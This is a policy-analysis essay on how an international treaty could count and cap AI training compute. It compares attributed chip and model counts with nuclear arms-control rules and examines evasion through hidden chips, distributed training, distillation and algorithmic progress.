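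Baker's record of nuclear verification systems is encouraging for declared sites. The strongest version of each type had no known major failures and detected the few serious attempts at violation. Early inspections against the spread of nuclear weapons repeatedly missed undeclared sites, however, and an attributed count would also miss undeclared chips. His claim therefore seems reasonable for training halls that count in full, where inspectors only have to establish that the chips are there. Inference halls are more like the 56 disabled Trident tubes, because crews could reverse the conversion, and the United States and Russia never settled how permanent a conversion had to be.

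## Could a model type carry an attributed value?

Counting chips limits how much training a country can do but doesn't show which models the chips produced. A closer copy of the missile rule would assign a fixed amount of training compute to each type of AI model, as START I assigned ten warheads to every SS-18. No published proposal appears to do this, so the rules here are illustrations unless a source is named.

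A model type's attributed value would count once, regardless of the number of copies, because copying a finished model requires no training. START I, by contrast, multiplied the value attributed to a missile type by the number of missiles. The parties could add a model type's value to a national total or compare it with a limit on single models, such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP.

### Counting by size

The obvious counterpart to a missile's throw-weight is a model's parameter count. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so if the treaty fixed the number of tokens per parameter, the parameter count alone would give a value. For a dense model with 4 × 10^11 parameters, three assumed ratios give these values:

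| Assumed tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Attributed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 400 trillion | 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

The values differ fifty-fold, but judging by published models, the realistic spread for a dense model of this size is perhaps fivefold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter, based on Erben and colleagues' compute figure. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 58 tokens per parameter, or more if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues write that developers have trained on dozens of trillions of tokens, so 40 trillion is plausible but 400 trillion is far beyond that.

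The ratio of tokens to parameters changes with model size, however. If Meta had trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, it would have used 1,950 tokens per parameter and 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A rule that assumed 39 tokens per parameter would have attributed 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to that model, a fiftieth of the true figure.

The compute a model needs also depends on its design. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters that uses a tenth of them for each token needs a tenth of the compute for the same text. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with simpler operations on one-bit numbers, and Erben and colleagues calculate that this could cut the six operations to the equivalent of 0.16. A treaty would need a separate value for each design, and inspectors would have to know which design each model used.

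Developers often keep parameter counts secret, but outsiders can estimate them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests 201 models on up to 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. A model has to store such facts in its parameters, so larger models answer more questions correctly. Li calibrated the test on 93 models of known size, and its 90 percent range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. The number of tokens in the treaty formula also grows with the number of parameters, so attributed compute grows with the square of model size, and a threefold error in size becomes a ninefold error in compute. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, Li also found that total parameters predict factual knowledge better than active parameters, but the compute formula needs the active number.

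Few researchers have wanted to regulate models by parameter count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that two groups of researchers preferred training compute because it is easier to monitor, though they noted that the two measures correlate.

### Counting by cluster and dates

The treaty could instead credit a model with all the compute its cluster could have performed between the start and end of training. Llama 3.1 405B's 16,384 H100s would add 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP per day at full rated speed. At 40 percent utilisation, the run would have lasted 68 days, and the model would count as 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times its estimated compute.

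To check this value, inspectors would need to confirm only the number of chips and the dates, not the model's size, design or data. If the developer could not prove the dates, the treaty could set a default of 120 days, the upper end of the usual range for large runs. Llama 3.1 405B would then count as 1.7 × 10^26, which would give Meta a good reason to keep records that inspectors trusted.

The difficulty is deciding which model the training days belong to. Suppose a developer trains one model for 68 days but declares ten models, each trained for about a week. Each would count as about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act. Inspectors would have to establish that each "model" was the starting point for the next by comparing stored copies. A stricter rule would count all of a cluster's time since the last declared model toward the next one. That rule would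 require only dates, but it would also count any unrelated work on the cluster toward the new model.

The count would not include compute used outside the cluster. Erben and colleagues point out that a hardware estimate cannot include work on machines the developer cannot access, such as those of another company whose model supplies training data.

### The highest value in a family

Developers often release a model in several sizes, or update one model many times. Under a rule like SALT II's "once MIRVed, all MIRVed", a treaty could count every model in such a family at the highest compute shown for any one of them.

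This would make it harder to pass off a heavily trained model as a more lightly trained model in the same family, but it would also greatly overcount small models. The invented 8-billion-parameter model, at 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, would be legal under MIRI's limit. If it were counted as a member of Llama 3.1 405B's family, it would be assigned 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, far over the limit.

A developer would therefore want to rename the small model and call it a separate type. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of single models, because two models may differ only by a little extra training. They leave open how to draw the boundary.

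### What would make two models the same type?

SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), used a 5 percent rule to separate new missile types from existing ones, and it also covered missiles still in development. Each side could develop one new type of light ICBM, whose dimensions and weights became fixed at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. Over the last twelve of those launches, no measurement could vary by more than 10 percent from one flight to another. After that, every missile of the type had to stay within 5 percent of the fixed values.

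An AI treaty could use parameter count, the share of parameters active at once, and number format in the same way, and fix them when the developer releases the model. Two models with 4.0 × 10^11 and 4.1 × 10^11 parameters would then belong to the same type, even if one had received ten times as much training as the other. A developer could also keep training a released model for months without changing any of these features, since training changes the parameters' values but not their number.

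A better definition would group models built from the same trained starting point into one type. Li's work suggests that outsiders could test for this, because two models that share an origin tend to give the same wrong answers to obscure questions. Li reports that this overlap distinguishes models with shared parameters, models trained further from a common base, and models retrained from scratch. A developer trying to evade a treaty could presumably train the shared mistakes away.

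If a model's type follows its descent, the parties still have to decide how much further training makes a new type. They might copy the 5 percent rule, so that a model becomes a new type once further training adds more than 5 percent to its original compute. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B to follow instructions added about 1 percent, so the fine-tuned model would stay in its type. DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of DeepSeek-R1's compute on this later stage, called post-training, so R1 would be a new type.

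Inspectors could apply this rule only if they knew how much compute the developer had added, which is the measurement that attribution was supposed to avoid. The rule would also miss some large gains in ability. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent of the original compute.

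Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the additional training itself. Their draft treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans post-training runs of more than 10^23 FLOP. This is the only numerical limit on post-training in the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. It is strict, since Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B.

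### Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

Developers can also combine models, or use a strong model to train a weaker one (distillation). Published accounting rules differ on how much of the earlier training should count toward the new model. The table applies narrower and wider rules to four invented cases.

| New model | Narrower count (FLOP) | Wider count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with 2 × 10^24 from a base of 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
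| Merged from two versions of that base, each with 3 × 10^24 of its own training | 2.6 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| Built from ten separate models of 10^25 each | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Distilled with 10^24 from a teacher of 2 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes limits on the most powerful AI, uses the wider count for fine-tuned and distilled models. It adds the base model's compute to a fine-tuned model's total and the teacher's compute to a distilled model's total. Erben and colleagues use the narrower count for merged models, counting the shared base once and adding the compute from separate training. For a model built from ten others, they would take the highest value of any component. They concede that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no sign of this.

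The choice matters most for distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an argument by Pistillo and Villalobos that a developer could train a teacher above a threshold, never release it, and use it to produce a marketable model below the threshold. The developer could do this openly under a rule that applies only to released models, but a ban on large training runs would make the teacher illegal, so the developer would have to hide its training.

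A type rule could close this gap by giving every new model at least the highest value of any model used to make it. The distilled model in the table would then count as 2 × 10^25. However, Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. If a student fine-tuned one on a single computer, the resulting model would be assigned a value above MIRI's limit.

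The parties could exempt models that existed when the treaty took effect by listing them by name, as SALT II exempted 177 old American launchers. Casper and colleagues propose a similar exemption for free open models, but suggest that regulators might still count models the developer itself had released recently, for example within six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and leave the earlier training out of its compute total.

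### A missile has a maximum load

Even with a good definition of a type, a model's size would not limit the compute used to train it in the way a missile's size limits its warheads. The invented missile with a throw-weight of 3,000 kg could not lift more than 17 reentry vehicles of 170 kg, even if it carried nothing else. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters has no such physical limit. Its developer can go from 20 training tokens per parameter to 1,000 by collecting or generating more text and running the chips for longer, though the extra training probably helps less and less.

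Of the three values, only the one based on cluster and dates gives a true maximum, because only the chips and the time available set a limit. A value based on size is a guess at normal practice. The highest value in a family depends on what the developer has already disclosed.

Missile tests also gave the other side evidence that the owner could not easily hide. For models, the nearest equivalent is a test of the finished product. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so a table relating test scores to compute would soon go out of date. Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. But across 100 models with known release dates, Li found no clear improvement over time in how many facts a model of a given size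 knew. Questions about obscure facts would therefore stay useful for longer, but they measure a model's size, not the compute used to make it.

### A floor under declarations

Although model size can't cap compute, it can expose declarations that are implausibly low, much as START I's 40 percent rule kept a light test load from giving a large missile a low count. A compute treaty could let developers declare their own figures but count each model as the highest of three numbers:

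1. the declared compute;
2. a size floor, such as six operations per active parameter for each of 20 tokens per parameter;
3. a cluster floor, such as 20 percent of what the chips could have done between the confirmed dates.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the size floor would be 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP and the cluster floor about 1.9 × 10^25. An honest declaration of 3.8 × 10^25 would be counted in full because it exceeds both floors. If Meta had declared a tenth of that, the declared figure would have fallen below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the size floor would have raised the counted value to 2.0 × 10^25. Lying could therefore have reduced the model's counted compute by at most about half.

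Erben and colleagues propose a different safeguard, in which regulators would take the geometric mean of a developer's hardware and model estimates (the square root of their product). That works well for honest mistakes. But if a developer correctly reported 4 × 10^25 from hardware and falsely reported 4 × 10^23 from parameters, the mean would be 4 × 10^24, a tenth of the true figure. Taking the higher estimate would remove the gain from falsifying only one. It would make little difference to honest developers, because the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average in the 23 cases that Erben and colleagues examined.

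Each floor also limits a form of evasion that the other misses. A developer could keep the size floor low by training a small model for a very long time. With 10^11 parameters and 100 trillion tokens, the true figure would be 6 × 10^25 but the size floor only 1.2 × 10^24. At 40 percent utilisation, the cluster floor would still be 3 × 10^25. If the developer shortened the declared dates of a large model's run, the cluster floor would fall but the size floor would not. To evade both floors, the developer would have to hide chips or dates as well as the model's size.

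Inspectors could check the size without reading the model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters fills about 800 gigabytes, so the size of the stored file would be strong evidence. A rival government might not need to visit to check a released model. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how accurately it predicts the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which larger models do more accurately. The estimate is deliberately low, which suits a floor because errors would more often let a developer off than accuse it falsely. For all 16 tested models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the estimate did not exceed the total number of parameters. However, a floor based on total parameters would be too high for such models. The method also assumes that nobody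 is trying to disguise the model.

Some honest developers would still be assigned more compute than they used. A laboratory that trained a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on only one trillion tokens, perhaps to study how learning begins, would use 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model would count as 1.9 × 10^25, eight times as much. The treaty could allow such a laboratory a lower count if the laboratory opened its records to inspectors.

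## What would an attributed count miss?

Overcounting under a treaty harms the owner of the data centre or model, while undercounting harms the other side, because a rival could exceed the limit while appearing to comply. An attributed count could be too low because it left out some chips, or because developers spread their work over groups of chips too small to count. Developers could also learn to train better models with the same number of operations, and countries could build up capacity during a pause and use it later. Several of these problems would affect a cap on measured compute just as much.

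### Chips outside the count

An attributed value applies only to a data centre that someone has declared or found. Estimates of smuggled AI chips give some idea of how well outsiders can count such hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips reached China in breach of American export rules by the end of 2025. An estimate based on indictments and press reports of chips leaving legal supply chains has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Another, based on the number of sellers in China's grey market and the volumes they handle, has a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

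Public allegations, most of them unproven in court, cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly smuggled into China. The amount of undetected smuggling is a guess, and Epoch AI assumes that detection catches 10 to 80 percent of the trade. The same report implies that China bought legally or made for itself about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so the country's total could be between 1.5 and 2.8 million. That range is about four times as wide as the illustrative ceiling of 317,000 chips. If Beijing declared 1.5 million, an outsider with this evidence could not tell whether it had left out another million.

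These chips were hidden from Washington, though, and Chinese law does not forbid selling them. A treaty would require Beijing to declare them, so the range shows how poorly outsiders can count but is little evidence of how many chips a government would conceal.

Sales and customs records can reduce the number of chips without a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace the owners of most chips still unattributed in Epoch AI's data, which would leave about a million unattributed worldwide. Mismatched records can also point to missing chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

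Finding the buildings gets harder as they shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Prospect of finding it by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on so small a building | Good, if nobody hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Almost none |

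Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier for satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and large hospitals have similar loads, so electricity records are of limited help. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a government hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 32 percent of the illustrative ceiling. They also note that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

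An attributed count is less likely to miss very large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the largest took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, which gives satellites plenty of time to spot them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that permits and company statements are not enough alone and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

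The best way to deal with hidden sites is probably to track chips instead of buildings, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make their high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at those few plants could register every new chip before it left. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to search for hidden stock only once, when the treaty began.

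An attributed count could still miss chips that have already been sold. New START's inspectors began with fifteen years of START I data about the other side's missiles, but the United States and China have no comparable data about each other's chips. A cap on measured compute would have the same problem, because inspectors can't measure compute on machines they haven't found.

### Clusters below the threshold

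A treaty that registered every computer with an AI chip would be unworkable, so proposals exempt small owners. MIRI's draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, and MIRI later added a memory limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) prompted that change. It simulates whether a well-funded developer could train a large model within two years across many exempt clusters joined by ordinary internet connections.

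He finds that it could, but at a steeply rising cost. The sites cannot exchange results often enough, so some of the work is wasted, and their limited memory forces the developer to train a smaller model than it would like.

| Limit exceeded (FLOP) | Who set it | Hardware cost | Useful share of the operations | Single-site run giving an equally good model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft treaty | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
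| 10^25 | EU AI Act | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's 2025 law on advanced AI | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Going from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies the cost by more than 120 but yields a model only about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2 × 10^25. At the middle level, Rahman estimates the cost at roughly three times that of training in one place. The low limit is the vulnerable one, because many organisations can afford $1.6 million.

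These figures are extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of MIRI's limit. Rahman fitted his efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then applied them to up to 250 times as many copies and to models up to 300 times as large. He considers the general finding robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10^26. His assumption of ample training text favors the evader, but his assumptions about efficiency at larger scales are mostly pessimistic.

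The new memory limit helps less than MIRI first reported. Rahman's paper, published a month later, finds that it raises the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by about 50 percent instead of nearly doubling it.

Rahman also rated the ways of catching such an operation:

| Measure | Against companies and other groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
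| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

No measure rates high against a state, which is the opponent that matters in a treaty. Rahman's case for optimism is that the first four measures reinforce one another. Wasteful training needs more chips, so their absence is more likely to show up in a register. More sites mean more technicians who might talk, and inspectors who found one site might find evidence leading to the others. But the location checks would need features that today's chips lack.

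Exempting small clusters would weaken both an attributed cap and a measured one. If the treaty counted every registered chip in a country, in clusters of any size, it would leave out only those of exempt owners. The illustrative limit on each hall works only if a run stays in one hall. Sevilla and Troynikov, cited by Rahman, judged that a developer could join 23 large data centres with 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable for a single run. A measured cap would add up that run's operations wherever they took place, if inspectors could tell that they belonged together. An attributed cap would have to treat halls with fast connections between them as one.

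### Better algorithms

A FLOP ceiling limits arithmetic, but developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), relying on a 2024 study, says that the compute needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of roughly two to six each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of 2.83, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers about 3.5 from the length of the tasks models can complete. Direct comparisons vary even more widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with similar training compute and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale, with a median of 0.4.

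Small differences in the rate add up quickly. The table shows how many times more compute a developer would need today to match what a fixed ceiling will allow later. The first row uses Rahman's assumption for a treaty like MIRI's, which would also restrict research on algorithms.

| Yearly improvement | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| 2 times | 8 | 32 |
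| 2.83 times | 23 | 180 |
| 3.5 times | 43 | 525 |
| 6 times | 216 | 7,800 |

Hidden sites would also matter more each year. A site of 9,600 H100-equivalents, the illustrative limit for one hall, is close to the smallest size that satellites reliably find. After one year of improvement at 2.83 times a year, 3,400 chips could match what such a site can train today. After a little more than two years, 1,000 chips could.

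A cap on compute would still slow AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and a cap would remove the progress that comes from this growth. It might also slow improvements in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that many measured gains may result from larger compute budgets, which have grown about fourfold a year, rather than a steady stream of new ideas. Nobody has been able to test this under an actual cap.

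The arms treaties left a similar gap. START I and New START counted warheads without regard to their accuracy, and neither limited accuracy. Against a hardened target such as a silo, halving a warhead's typical miss distance helps about as much as making its explosion eight times larger. The same number of warheads therefore threatened more silos as guidance improved. But each warhead could still destroy at most one silo if the silos were well separated, so the warhead count still limited how many could be destroyed. There is presumably also a limit to what 10^24 operations can produce, but nobody knows what it is.

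Measured and attributed caps share this gap because both are in FLOP. A table that gives each chip type a fixed rated speed would also miss gains from keeping chips busier, unless the treaty assumed full use from the start. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while rated computing capacity grew 2.6 times, as chips gained memory and faster connections. Instruments that counted operations would register the part of that gain that came from busier chips.

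### Capacity that grows during a pause

An agreement to stop training larger models does not by itself stop anyone from buying chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) analyzes how such growth affects a pause. It assumes that a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their models while their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. The later the follower resumes, the more chips it has and the less time the leader has to respond.

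| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Discovery rate needed to deter it, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The last column shows how often monitoring would expose a cheat. A rate of 0.032 per month means one discovery every 31 months on average. How long the pause can last then depends on two conditions.

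1. Cheating must not pay. Gan gives cooperation a value of 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. With these values the discovery rate, multiplied by the catch-up time, must be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383.
2. Monitoring must be worth its price. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times the discovery rate. Neither would therefore accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 per month.

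Both conditions hold only while catch-up takes at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the countries gain from the agreement.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides also carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
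| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research gains time by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. The 31.8 figure depends on the pause lasting 36 months. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up, and the model no longer applies.

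The months are not forecasts. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values the two countries place on survival and control, and calls the other national values illustrative. The main example also gives the leader a fixed twelve months to profit from its own breakout. If that time shrinks as well, the agreement lasts only 12.4 months. Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds, because a breakout would still succeed about two times in three at the minimum discovery rate. In the example, a follower that overtook the leader would fall behind again after the restart, so it would gain from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

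Compute has recently grown more slowly than Gan assumes. With a nine-month doubling time, his formula for two equal countries, where a twelve-month lead is decisive, puts the end of the agreement at about month 17 instead of month 12.4. Only the direction of the effect carries over from the example. In every variant that left any time to respond, that time had shrunk by month 24.

An attributed cap would preserve catch-up time better than a measured one. A cap on measured training would let chips accumulate in halls that serve customers, and catch-up time would shrink much as it does in Gan's model. A cap on installed chips would hold catch-up time roughly steady, since the decline in Gan's equations disappears when research capacity stops growing. But the inference discount would let catch-up time shrink again, because a country could keep adding chips to halls where they count at a tenth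 of the full rate.

### Who would have to agree to new values?

Revising the numbers could fix some of these gaps. Some fixes would be needed only under an attributed cap, and others under any cap in FLOP.

| Gap | Would a measured cap have it? | What revision could do |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | Yes | Nothing |
| Exempt small clusters | Yes | Lower the exemption or add a second measure |
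| One run across several halls | Mostly not | Count linked halls as one |
| Better algorithms | Yes | Lower the ceiling |
| Chips that outperform their rated speed | Mostly not | Raise the value for that type |
| Growth in inference halls | Yes, with no limit on chips at all | Shrink or cap the discount |

The need to revise compute definitions and thresholds is widely accepted. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work predicts that states will have to adjust what counts as AI compute as algorithms improve, and Koopmanschap and Barten write that thresholds must fall over time. So far, though, those revising them have not needed a rival's consent. MIRI changed its definition of a cluster in a blog post, and the US Commerce Department adds new measures to its export rules on its own authority.

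In a treaty, a new measure would shift the burden between the parties. By Rahman's hardware figures, the original limit on speed would let an owner keep 26 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips together without registering them, or 16 H100s, or 17 of Google's TPU v6e chips. The memory limit cuts the Huawei figure to ten and leaves the other two unchanged. The change may be technically sound, but Chinese negotiators would notice that, of the three, it affects only the Chinese chip.

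Lowering the ceiling would be harder still. Halving the illustrative limit of 317,000 after one year would take some 158,000 chips out of service, worth about $4 billion at Rahman's price of $25,000 for an H100. START I gave each side seven years to make its reductions. The United States and China would have to accept the cut, as would any other countries with large data centres that the treaty bound. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are home to key suppliers, would have less say over the values but would have to help register the chips.

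The arms treaties offer two precedents for deciding such things. SALT's Standing Consultative Commission could not issue rulings, so one unwilling party could block any change. When START I left a technical question to its joint commission, it specified which rule would apply until the commission decided. START I's approach suits compute better because the parties would still have a rule during a deadlock.

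An illustrative treaty would include a modest annual reduction that stopped only if both sides agreed. A ceiling that fell by a third each year would go from 317,000 chips to about 94,000 in three years, enough to offset algorithms that improved 1.5-fold a year. If they improved 2.83-fold a year, the lower ceiling would still allow nearly seven times as much as the original ceiling did at the start. The parties could agree to faster cuts, but they would first have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and published estimates of three-year improvement range from eightfold to more than two hundredfold.
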